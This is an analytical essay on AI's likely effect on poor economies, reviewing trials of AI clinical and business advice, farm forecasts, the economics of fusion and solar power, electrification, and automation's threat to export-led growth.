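Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the rich-country average. Clinical officers, who train for three years, therefore provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in a baby's heartbeat and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says the child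 would otherwise "have just gone home".

Penda and OpenAI first studied AI Consult across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that officers who had the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Doctors identified the errors by reading the officers' notes afterwards, so these figures do not show whether patients got better.

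*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. The two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but even this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

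The officers' written work clearly improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had AI. The AI cost four cents a patient, not counting computers, software or training, and patients whose officers had it spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

This result is disappointing, but AI may still be useful in clinics. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI, which left little to improve, and Penda already audits its officers' work. A clinic with worse care might gain more. The trial would have needed over 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital stays. AI Consult also ran on GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's models.

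But a better model would not solve every problem. In a review of 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, experts judged 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts considered the officers' decision to follow or ignore it unjustified in 72% of cases.

Health workers in Kano, Nigeria, had a similar difficulty. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 community health workers write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after reading an AI's comments. A doctor examined the same patient and later rated both versions without being told which was which. The study covered 660 patients at two private clinics. Because the doctor decided on all treatment, the study measured the quality of the plans rather than patients' recovery.

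Health workers using the AI changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said it had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors saw little difference. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%, and diagnoses did not improve. Health workers accepted about a third of the AI's suggestions but were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

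The AI had mixed effects on laboratory testing. Tests that doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. After reading the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer of these tests for malaria but more for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Abaluck and colleagues also asked university doctors to judge the plans for 59 patients from written notes alone. These doctors strongly preferred the plans revised with AI, while the doctors who had examined the same patients did not. The university doctors had more training and may have seen long-term benefits that the others missed, particularly for high blood pressure. But AI is very good at making notes look thorough, so studies that rely on notes, like Penda's first one, may overstate how useful it is.

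### Reading medical images

AI has a better record in reading medical images, a narrower task for which specialists are scarce. All low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In a randomised trial with about 1,000 patients, eye clinics in Bangladesh saw 39.5% more diabetes patients per day when they used AI to check photographs for this damage. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up on a referral if AI read their retinal images than if they had to wait for a person to read them.

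Both trials measured how well the clinics worked but not how many people kept their sight. More screening helps only if someone can treat the patients it identifies, and whether it is worth the money depends on what a clinic already has. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, where clinics were already taking chest X-rays, AI screened them for tuberculosis more cheaply and accurately than radiologists did. In Nigeria, taking portable X-ray machines with AI to temporary screening camps added a lot to the cost and found only eight more cases than asking people about their symptoms.

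The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. That share comes from a review that found 9,762 studies of AI health tools, of which 17 measured the effects of tools for front-line staff in places with few resources. The count therefore excludes good trials in well-equipped hospitals. Still, 17 studies give a health minister very little evidence for deciding what to buy.

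### Advice and weather forecasts for farmers

In Nigeria, a single government adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. In-person advice costs $30–$35 per farmer a year, according to the World Bank, while a phone service can cost as little as 15 cents.

A government phone service in the Indian state of Odisha provides the best evidence that cheap advice works. It now reaches more than 7 million farmers, and a 2025 randomised evaluation found that it improved farming methods, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service began in 2018 and added AI later, so the evaluation provides good evidence for advice by phone but little evidence of how much AI adds. AI could tailor the advice to each farm and answer questions in the farmer's own language.

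The figures for AI services themselves are larger but less reliable. Farmers who use Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser available in seven African countries, get 1.4 to 1.9 times the yields of neighbours who don't. But these farmers chose to sign up, and the World Bank points out that they may be better managers or have more money for fertiliser. There is also a risk of harm if a chatbot gives the wrong pesticide dose, which can poison someone or ruin a crop, and many of these families eat what they grow.

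Weather forecasts avoid some of these problems because experts can check one forecast before millions of farmers use it. In Telangana, another Indian state, researchers randomly chose villages to receive an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that the rain would come later than they expected planted less land and spent less on seed and fertiliser, while those who learned it would come earlier spent more. The World Bank estimates that the benefits are more than half those of a large irrigation scheme.

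The Telangana trial tested the value of a good forecast, not whether AI makes better ones. AI's main contribution is making good forecasts affordable for more governments. Conventional forecasting needs powerful computers and large amounts of data, but a trained AI model may run on a laptop. Google's Flood Hub already gives 80 countries free flood forecasts comparable to those available in Europe.

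### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave about 640 Kenyan small-business owners either an AI adviser, which ran on GPT-4 and was available over WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to sales or profits. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those with weaker businesses did about 8% worse. Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed and how well they carried them out.

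This casts some doubt on the idea that AI can make up for missing expertise, since it hurt the owners who most needed a business adviser. The health workers in Kano also had trouble telling good advice from bad, and in Edo the students who were already ahead gained the most. Someone who reads an AI's result from a retinal scan has much less to judge. Better models should reduce the problem by giving users less bad advice to filter out, but shopkeepers will still have to decide whether a sensible suggestion suits their shop.

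### Whether better services raise incomes

M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, shows that a digital service can help many people without speeding up growth much. Economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that it lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the total, out of poverty and led about 185,000 women to take up business or retail work.

Yet Kenya's income per person grew by only about 2% a year in the decade after M-Pesa launched in 2007. Growth might have been slower without M-Pesa, but any effect was too small to bring Kenya much closer to rich countries. Moving 2% of households from just below the poverty line to just above it matters a great deal to them but adds almost nothing to GDP.

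AI should raise productivity more than a payment service does, because it can change what people know and how they farm. How much more depends on several assumptions, which are easy to see in the Edo trial. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the English lessons will raise each student's earnings by 14% and bring benefits worth 161 to 260 times their cost. The table compares their calculation with a more cautious one.

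| Step | The researchers' assumptions | More cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in English, standard deviations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share of the gain that lasts into working life | All | Half |
| Rise in earnings per standard deviation | About 59% | 20% |
| Rise in earnings | 14% | 2.4% |
| Yearly earnings without the programme | $2,800–$4,500 | $1,500 |
| Extra earnings per year | $392–$630 | $36 |
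| Present value of 40 years of extra earnings | $7,767–$12,517 | About $710 |
| Benefit per dollar, at $48 a student | 161–260 | About 15 |

Both columns assume that students start work at 20, work for 40 years and earn the same percentage more each year, with future income discounted at 3% a year. The researchers had no Nigerian figures for how test scores affect pay, so they used Kenyan ones, which show a very large effect. In rich countries, people who score one standard deviation higher earn closer to 20% more. The researchers' earnings figures are also at purchasing-power parity, while the $48 cost appears to be in ordinary dollars. Mixing the two makes the programme look several times more profitable than it is. The cautious column uses an illustrative wage at market exchange rates.

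Even on the cautious assumptions, the lessons are worth about 15 times their cost. But both versions of the estimate assume that better English makes a worker more productive. If it mostly helps one applicant get an office job instead of another, the country as a whole doesn't benefit from the student's gain.

The effect on growth is small and slow. If every child in a country took the course once and later earned 2.4% more because of it, GDP would be about 2% higher after 40 years, when everyone who had missed the course had retired. That would add around 0.06 percentage points a year to growth. If AI tutoring throughout school had ten times the effect, it would add about half a point a year, which would be remarkable for an education policy but still a small fraction of the growth in Amodei's dream scenario.

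AI advice to farmers could bring gains within a season. Farming makes up roughly a sixth of sub-Saharan Africa's output, so if AI raised output by 10% on every farm at no extra cost, the region's GDP would rise by a little under 2%. This would be a one-time gain unless the advice kept improving. Larger harvests would also lower food prices, which would help people in cities but leave farmers with only part of the gain. The larger benefit might come later, if farms could grow enough food with fewer workers and those who left could find better-paid work.

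## Electricity from fusion, solar power and the grid

A student needs only a charged phone to use a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Irrigation pumps, cold stores, factories and robots need far more electricity, and every rich country uses a lot of it. The United States uses more than 12,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, China about 7,000 and India about 1,400. In sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, the figure is around 200, roughly enough to run one small refrigerator.

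Some of the link between electricity use and income exists because people buy air conditioners as they get richer. Poor people also spend little on electricity now. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, 200 kilowatt-hours a year cost $24, about 1% of a $2,000 income, so even free power would save them little on what they already use. Cheap energy can raise incomes much only if it leads to new uses.

AI also runs on electricity. Prasanna (2026), in *Grids Will Decide the Global South's AI Future*, calls affordable, reliable power the central constraint on AI in poorer countries. Excluding China, these countries have about half of the world's internet users but only 10% of its data-centre capacity. The constraint affects hosting AI more than using it, since a clinic in Kano can use a model that runs in Europe. Robots and electric tractors, however, need power where they work. The Tony Blair Institute's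 *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) warns that power projects built for data centres generally do not have to supply anyone else, so hosting may not help people nearby much.

### The hopes for fusion

The World Economic Forum's *Is the world ready for the transformational power of fusion?* (January 2025) suggests that fusion may have its greatest impact in South Asia and Africa, because renewable power is "sparse" there and electricity needs will grow nearly tenfold by the end of the century. It cites an MIT estimate that fusion could add $68 trillion to $175 trillion to world GDP. The essay presents the views of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company that hopes to sell fusion plants, so it is partly a sales pitch. Africa has few solar farms despite its plentiful sunshine, and a panel in the Sahel produces well over 50% more electricity than the same panel in Germany.

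Several AI leaders have linked AI to fusion. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at Davos in January 2024 that AI would need an energy breakthrough, and named fusion and cheaper solar power as candidates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described fusion as one way AI could bring about an age of abundance. Both have an interest in fusion's success, since Altman has backed the fusion company Helion, and Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems and agreed to buy half the output of its first power plant.

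### How fusion works, and where it stands

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atoms to join, as the sun does. Most designs heat deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees. The two fuse into helium and release neutrons, which heat a surrounding blanket. That heat makes steam to turn a turbine. The fuel must be hot enough and dense enough, and hold its heat for long enough, for the reaction to sustain itself. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, uses magnets to hold a thin gas for a long time. Laser machines crush a tiny pellet to very high density for an instant.

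In fusion research, Q is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, has achieved a Q above 1. It first did so in 2022, but its lasers drew about 100 times more energy from the grid than the fusion released. A power plant has to generate enough electricity to run its own magnets, pumps and heaters and still have some left to sell.

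| Machine | Planned output | State in late 2026 | Next dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS) | 50–100 MW of fusion power, no electricity | Final assembly | Start-up within months |
| ARC (CFS) | 400 MW of electricity | Published design | Power to the grid in the early 2030s |
| Orion (Helion) | 50 MW of electricity | Under construction | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030 |
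| ITER (33 countries) | 500 MW of fusion power, no electricity | Seven of nine main sections in place | Research from 2034, deuterium-tritium fuel from 2039 |

CFS has raised the most money. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) puts its total funding at $4 billion, about 30% of everything the fusion industry has raised. Its new superconducting magnets should let a fairly small tokamak perform like a much larger one. The magnets were the main technical doubt about SPARC, and Shankland, who works for CFS, reports that 13 of them have gone through testing with nearly identical results. SPARC's design calls for a Q above 10, so it could fall well short of that target and still reach a Q of 1. In June 2026 CFS also published papers that it says confirm ARC will produce more electricity than it uses. In Gibney's *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will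 deliver electricity to grid* (2026), outside researchers say that only results from a working reactor could validate those predictions.

According to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Helion once expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, but now aims only to show that Polaris can turn some fusion energy into electricity, which is much easier. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to make up for the energy it loses. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, doubts that Helion can keep its fuel ions much hotter than the electrons around them, as its design requires. Helion replies that it recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume and can do so before the ions cool.

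ITER, the international tokamak in France, shows how engineering problems can delay a fusion project. Its builders first planned to switch it on in 2018, then in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that cooling pipes cracked, forcing engineers to replace about 23 kilometres of them, and that steel sections were so warped that their edges were misaligned by up to two centimetres. Under the new schedule (ITER, 2024), the machine is due to reach full magnetic power in 2036 and begin fusion with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Assembly has gone better since. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth section almost six months early, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in late November.

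AI already helps with fusion physics. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained a system to shape the plasma, the hot gas inside a tokamak, by adjusting the machine's magnets. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict a damaging instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to avoid it. DeepMind now works with CFS on how to run SPARC. Much more capable AI could also search for better magnets and reactor designs, a possibility that published cost studies take little account of. But better plasma control would not have fixed ITER's misshapen steel parts, and engineers still have to build each machine, run it, find out which parts the neutrons have damaged, and build the next one.

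### Why cheap fuel does not make cheap power

Fusion fuel costs next to nothing. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter?*, put it at about $0.12 per megawatt-hour, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Almost all of the cost is in building the plant and paying interest on the money. For a plant that costs P dollars per kilowatt of capacity, runs for a share u of the year and lasts n years, the capital cost of each kilowatt-hour at interest rate r is

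cost = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ (8,760 × u)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table applies this to an illustrative fusion plant that costs $6,000 per kilowatt, runs 85% of the time and lasts 30 years. The solar farm in the last column costs $700 per kilowatt, close to the recent world average, lasts equally long and produces 20% of what it would in constant full sun.

| Interest rate | Fusion plant, cents per kWh | Fusion plant, with interest during six years of construction | Solar farm, cents per kWh |
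|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 11 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 12.3 | 18 | 6.1 |

These figures leave out staff, repairs and fuel. Developers in poor countries often pay 10–15% interest because lenders see more risk there, so power from the same fusion plant could cost two or three times as much in Malawi as in Virginia. High interest rates also make solar power more expensive, but solar farms are much cheaper to begin with and take months rather than years to build.

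The $6,000 is also optimistic, since it is roughly what earlier studies expected for the tenth plant of its kind. Böhnlein and colleagues ran thousands of simulations using cost assumptions from 56 of these studies. For tokamaks and similar magnetic designs, the median cost of electricity was 20.7 cents per kilowatt-hour from a first plant and about 11.5 cents from a tenth, at 7% interest. Those figures are in 2018 dollars, and inflation since then would add around 30%. Böhnlein's team is sceptical of nuclear power in general, but its inputs come largely from fusion specialists' own designs. Industry reports summarised in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) give similar figures of 15–20 cents for the first commercial plants in the 2030s, and 6–10 cents only after a lot of learning and expansion.

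The fall in cost by the tenth plant depends on the experience rate, the percentage by which cost drops each time total production doubles. The tenth plant comes after 3.3 doublings, so a fall from about $12,600 per kilowatt for the first plant to $6,100 for the tenth implies a rate of nearly 20%. Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion’s future economics* gives historical rates of 23% for solar modules, 12% for onshore wind and 2% for nuclear fission. Factories make solar panels by the million, whereas contractors build large, complicated plants a few at a time and adapt each to its site.

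Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated a rate of 2–8% from fusion's size and complexity. In the IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, Tang said this was a large departure from earlier assumptions. At those rates, the tenth plant would still cost $9,500–$11,800 per kilowatt. Small machines that could be mass-produced might do better, which is one reason to take an interest in Helion's approach despite the doubts about its physics.

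The World Economic Forum essay's claim that fusion is the cheapest reliable power is premature. MIT research on fusion's role in future power systems found that fusion could supply a large share of the world's electricity if plants cost a few thousand dollars per kilowatt, but a much smaller share if they cost more.

### Small grids and unpaid bills

Any power plant can fail without warning, and the rest of the grid must make up the loss within seconds or customers lose power. Engineers therefore try to keep the largest single plant below about 10% of demand. Kenya's demand peaks at about 2,400 megawatts, which suggests a limit of 240 megawatts. One ARC fusion plant would produce 400 megawatts, as much as Malawi's entire grid delivers at its peak. That could meet the present electricity needs of about 15 million people in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa.

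Kenya's grid could take Orion's 50 megawatts today, but Land and Climate Review's *Nuclear fusion will change the world* describes most planned fusion plants as gigawatt-sized. India, whose demand has reached 250 gigawatts, could absorb dozens of these. Smaller countries could share a plant if strong power lines joined their grids, but those lines are expensive, and the governments would have to trust each other to keep the power flowing.

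Even very cheap power becomes expensive by the time it reaches the customer. Nigeria's distribution companies lose, or fail to collect payment for, nearly 40% of the electricity they receive. Suppose a utility buys power at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, spends another 5 cents on wires and staff, and gets paid for 60% of what it buys. It must charge 21.7 cents to break even. If fusion halved the price of power to 4 cents, the break-even price would fall to 15 cents. If the utility instead kept paying 8 cents but used meters, new cables and bill collectors to cut its losses to 10%, the break-even price would fall to 14.4 cents, slightly lower than with fusion.

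Few utilities charge enough to break even. A World Bank study in 2016 found that only two of 39 African countries, Uganda and the Seychelles, recovered the full cost of their electricity. Utilities that lose money on each new customer have little reason to connect more, and they fall behind on payments to power plants. In 2025 Nigerian generating companies said the power market owed them about 4 trillion naira ($2.6 billion). An investor who needs 30 years of reliable payments to recover the cost of a fusion plant would want a government guarantee or a very high return.

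### The solar boom

Solar panels avoid several of these problems because a household or factory can buy them without waiting for the utility. Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, about twice as much as the year before, according to the energy think tank Ember. The country's entire grid had about 46 gigawatts of generating capacity. Families, farmers and factory owners put the panels on roofs and fields without any overall plan, because electricity prices had soared and Chinese panels had become extremely cheap. By early 2025 solar power provided about a quarter of Pakistan's electricity.

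African imports surged slightly later. In the 12 months to June 2025, the continent bought 15 gigawatts of Chinese panels, 60% more than in the previous 12 months. Outside South Africa, imports had tripled in two years. If people installed all the panels Sierra Leone bought, they could generate 61% as much electricity as the country produced in 2023. Ember calculated that a panel in Nigeria could pay for itself within six months by replacing diesel, although that excludes the cost of the inverter, wiring and batteries. Import figures also overstate use, since some panels sit in warehouses or are re-exported.

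Batteries are making solar power useful after dark. Ember estimated in late 2025 that a large solar farm sells power for about 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour on average, and that storing half of it for the evening raises this to 7.6 cents. The higher price is about a third less than Böhnlein and colleagues' figure for a tenth fusion plant, before allowing for inflation, and companies are building such solar farms now. At this price, batteries can supply a town overnight but not through two weeks of monsoon cloud, when a steelworks or a large city would still need hydropower, gas or another source.

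In Pakistan, cheap solar power can also hurt people who can't buy it. The government owes many power plants fixed payments whether or not anyone uses their electricity. As better-off customers generate their own, the utility has to recover those payments from fewer people, which gives more of them a reason to install solar panels. Households that rent a single room can't do this because they have no roof for the panels.

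### Homes without power

About 730 million people had no electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and roughly 600 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank and its partner agencies, which count somewhat differently, put the world total at 666 million in 2023. Nearly everyone in Asia now has electricity, with India connecting hundreds of millions of people since 2000, but new connections in Africa have barely kept up with population growth.

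Mission 300, a programme that the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched in 2024, aims to bring electricity to 300 million Africans by 2030. By September 2025 it had reached about 30 million, with projects under way for more than 100 million others. It would then have to connect over 50 million people a year to meet its target. Sub-Saharan Africa's population grows by about 30 million a year, so many people would still lack power even if the programme fully succeeded.

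Part of the progress will come from mini-grids, which serve a single village, and from solar kits for individual homes. The smallest kits can light a few lamps and charge a phone. That is a real improvement on kerosene and enough power to use a chatbot, but not enough to run a mill or a welding shop.

### What electricity does for incomes

Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram ran the best-known experiment on electrification, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020). They offered households in 150 communities in western Kenya a grid connection at randomly chosen prices. Nearly everyone accepted when the connection was free, about a quarter accepted at $171, and hardly anyone did at the normal price of $398. Connecting a whole community would have cost about $658 per household, but the researchers' main estimate was that households valued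 a connection at only about $147.

The families who did get power used very little of it. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful effects on their income, health or children's test scores over the next few years, but they don't conclude that electricity is useless. Many of these families could not borrow to pay for a connection or an appliance, and the supply was unreliable. With better access to credit and fewer blackouts, they might have valued electricity more.

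Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas found something similar in India, where a national programme brought electricity to hundreds of thousands of villages. Villages of about 300 people gained little, but villages of about 2,000 gained enough to justify the cost. A bigger village has more customers for a new mill or repair shop. In a randomised trial in Uttar Pradesh, households that got basic solar power spent less on kerosene but did not save more, spend more overall or start more businesses.

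Other studies are more encouraging. Taryn Dinkelman estimated that rural electrification in South Africa raised women's employment by 9 percentage points, probably because electric stoves saved them hours of gathering wood. In Brazil, Molly Lipscomb and colleagues followed counties from 1960 to 2000 and found large improvements in development where geography had favoured hydropower. Neither study randomised who got power, so other advantages could explain part of the gains. But a few years is a short time to test the effects of electricity in a poor Kenyan village, because electricity may take decades to change what people do for a living.

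For businesses, the problem is often frequent power cuts. Hunt Allcott and colleagues estimated that shortages reduced the average Indian factory's revenue by 5–10%, and by much more if it had no generator. A government that wants growth soon would probably do best to give factories and market towns a reliable supply first. Connecting every remote farmhouse is easier to justify as fair than as a way to raise GDP.

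### What fusion could add, and when

If SPARC works in 2027 and ARC starts on time, the first commercial fusion power will reach the Virginia grid in the early 2030s. Other buyers will want to see ARC run for a year or two. If they then ordered their own and construction took six years, a second wave of plants would open around 2040. If the industry instead waited for ITER's results and then took ten years to build, the second wave would open closer to 2050. The European Commission's plan, described in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026), aims to have rules and finance in place by 2034, not to generate electricity by then.

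Poor countries would get fusion later still, if ordinary nuclear power is any guide. Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956. India had one by 1969, but Africa had none until 1984, when one opened in South Africa. As of 2026, it is still the only one operating on the continent. Fusion should be easier to license because it cannot have a runaway chain reaction. Even so, India might not have its first fusion plant until the 2040s, and most African countries are unlikely to have one by 2050. If powerful AI arrives soon, Amodei's five to ten years of 20% growth would be over by then.

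AI could bring these dates forward. Robots could lower the cost of building power plants, which is the largest part of fusion's cost, and better designs might make the machines smaller. But the same robots could also make and install solar panels, batteries and power lines, so cheaper construction would not necessarily make fusion cheaper than solar power.

Fusion would be most valuable where solar power is weakest. Bangladesh has 170 million people, little spare land and a long monsoon, so a compact plant that runs day and night would suit it well. Such plants might also suit heavy industry in India. The poorest countries could benefit without owning a plant, because fusion in Europe, China and Japan would reduce demand for gas and lower its price for countries that still import it. Over the next 15 years, though, any additional electricity for Africa's clinics, pumps and factories will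 have to come from solar panels, dams and gas, over power lines that have not yet been built.

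## Exports and jobs when machines do the work

A factory with reliable electricity still needs customers, and most of the world's spending money is in rich countries. Japan, South Korea and China developed by exporting goods made with cheap labour. AI could close that route by letting machines do the same work for less. It could also close the newer route of selling office work abroad, which India and the Philippines have taken.

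### What exports do for a poor country

Exports earn foreign currency. Malawi can print its own money, but a Chinese company selling tractors or solar panels wants dollars or yuan. Malawi can get those only by exporting, borrowing, or receiving money from investors, donors and Malawians living abroad.

Bangladesh's garment industry has far outgrown its home market. It sold about $39 billion of clothes abroad in the year to June 2025 and employs about 4 million people. To buy those clothes themselves, Bangladeshis would each have had to spend about $230 more, roughly a twelfth of average income.

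Selling to demanding foreign buyers can make firms better at their work. David Atkin, Amit Khandelwal and Adam Osman tested this with small rug makers in Egypt by randomly choosing which ones got the chance to sell to rich countries. The chosen firms' profits rose by 16–26%, and they made better rugs than the other firms when everyone wove the same design on the same loom.

A country can get some of these benefits without the others. An oil field earns plenty of foreign currency but employs few people. A garment factory full of robots might do the same.

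### Why cheap labour could lose its value

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could undo much of what poor countries have gained from trade. Whether a new technology hurts workers depends on whether employers want more or fewer of them at the old wage. In *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they point out that spinning machines raised a cotton worker's output about 500-fold, yet demand for workers grew. They fear that AI will reduce demand for workers, especially unskilled ones.

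Suppose that sewing a jacket takes half an hour of labour, which costs $10 in the United States and 50 cents in Bangladesh. Shipping and tariffs add $2 to the Bangladeshi jacket, which leaves it $7.50 cheaper. If an American robot could sew the jacket for $1.50, the American jacket would be $1 cheaper, even though the robot costs three times as much per jacket as the Bangladeshi worker. Bangladesh could not compete even if its workers sewed for nothing, because shipping and tariffs alone cost more than the robot. A Bangladeshi factory could buy robots too, but then it would need few of its workers.

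When machines displace workers within one country, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no institution can do this when the winners live in America and the losers in Bangladesh.

They apply similar reasoning to raw materials. In their model, rich countries combine their own skilled labour, L, with natural resources, N, that they buy from a poorer country:

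Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

The exporter earns a share 1 − γ of world output. If AI lets producers use skilled labour in place of some resources, γ rises and the exporter's share shrinks. If the share fell from 20% to 15%, world output would have to grow by a third for the exporter to earn as much as before.

Cristian Alonso and colleagues at the IMF reached a similar result for labour in 2022. In their model described earlier, a rich country gains more from robots because its wages are higher. In another version, robots replace unskilled workers but make skilled ones more productive. The poor country has more unskilled workers, so it specialises in the goods they make. Better robots push down the price of those goods, which discourages investment, and the poor country's GDP can fall rather than just grow more slowly.

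Neither result is inevitable. Korinek and Stiglitz think China could be among the winners, because it no longer depends on cheap labour. Both papers also predate ChatGPT and focus mainly on the risks to unskilled workers, whereas today's AI is better at the work educated people do at computers. The models are therefore a better guide to what capable, cheap robots would do than to what chatbots are doing now.

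### Fewer factory jobs before AI

Factories had become a weaker source of jobs well before modern AI. In 2016 the economist Dani Rodrik described "premature deindustrialization". Manufacturing's share of employment peaked at about 45% in Britain before the First World War, but at only about 16% in Brazil in the 1980s and 13% in India in 2002. Brazil and India were also much poorer when their shares peaked than the European countries had been. Rodrik blamed labour-saving technology and competition from imports, and found that Asia's manufacturing exporters had largely escaped the problem.

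Later data are somewhat more encouraging. Hagen Kruse and colleagues found that manufacturing's share of jobs had risen again in some African and Asian countries since the 2000s. But much of the African growth was in small, informal firms, which rarely export.

In 2024 manufacturing provided 22% of jobs in Viet Nam but only 7.4% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies*, an essay from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation. The region therefore has few factory jobs to lose, but it could miss out on jobs it might have gained as wages rose in Asia and manufacturers looked for cheaper locations.

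### What robots have done to trade so far

Industrial robots have been common in rich countries for decades, so economists can check whether automation led companies to move production back home (reshoring). The evidence is mixed.

Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots also imported more from poorer countries. Robots cut these industries' costs, so the industries produced more and needed more parts and materials. Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb studied Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016 and found that firms that adopted robots also tended to import more from lower-income countries and to open more subsidiaries there.

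Studies of particular places are more worrying. Marius Faber found that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to competition from them, and Adriana Kugler and colleagues found that workers in Colombia lost jobs and earnings. Astrid Krenz and colleagues found that one more robot per 1,000 manufacturing workers was associated with a 3.5% increase in reshoring.

These findings can all be true. A carmaker's robots might replace a welding shop in Mexico, while the carmaker's higher sales create work for a wiring supplier. Most of the robots in these studies made cars, electronics or metal goods. Hardly any sewed clothes, because limp fabric is hard for a machine to handle, so the studies provide little evidence about clothing, the industry in which poor countries usually start. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then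 announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia, which already knew how to make nearly all of its shoes.

Poor countries may have more to fear from robots in China than from robots in Europe or America. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If Chinese garment and toy factories can automate as wages rise, instead of moving somewhere cheaper, fewer jobs will move to countries like Ethiopia, even if no production returns to Europe or America.

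For now, the AI boom is creating factory work in countries that already make electronics. Waugh (2026) reports in *Trade in AI-Related Products* that American imports of AI-related products grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, while other imports grew by 3%. According to World Bank figures, low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of the world's exports of these products. The largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country.

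### Call centres and software firms

AI threatens exports of office work more directly, because a company can replace a call centre without robots. The World Bank puts employment in Philippine outsourcing at about 1.3 million. The industry's association, which uses a wider definition, counted 1.8 million workers and $38 billion in revenue in 2024 and expected both to grow in 2025.

India's technology industry was still growing in the year to March 2025. The trade body Nasscom estimated that revenue rose by 5% to $283 billion and employment rose by 126,000, or about 2%, to 5.8 million. But Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian software exporter, shrank from about 613,000 employees in June 2025 to 582,000 in December. Its chief executive attributed the decline to a mismatch of skills rather than to AI.

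AI changes quickly, so these totals are already dated, and other data look worse. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the steepest losses in occupations that AI can easily replace. In South Asia, AI has reduced monthly job listings by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most readily take over, and multinationals' subsidiaries have cut back more than local firms.

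Other studies suggest that AI increases outsourcing by making the workers more productive. A World Bank background paper on AI and services trade, by Paulo Bastos and Gaurav Nayyar, used American evidence and found no measurable effect.

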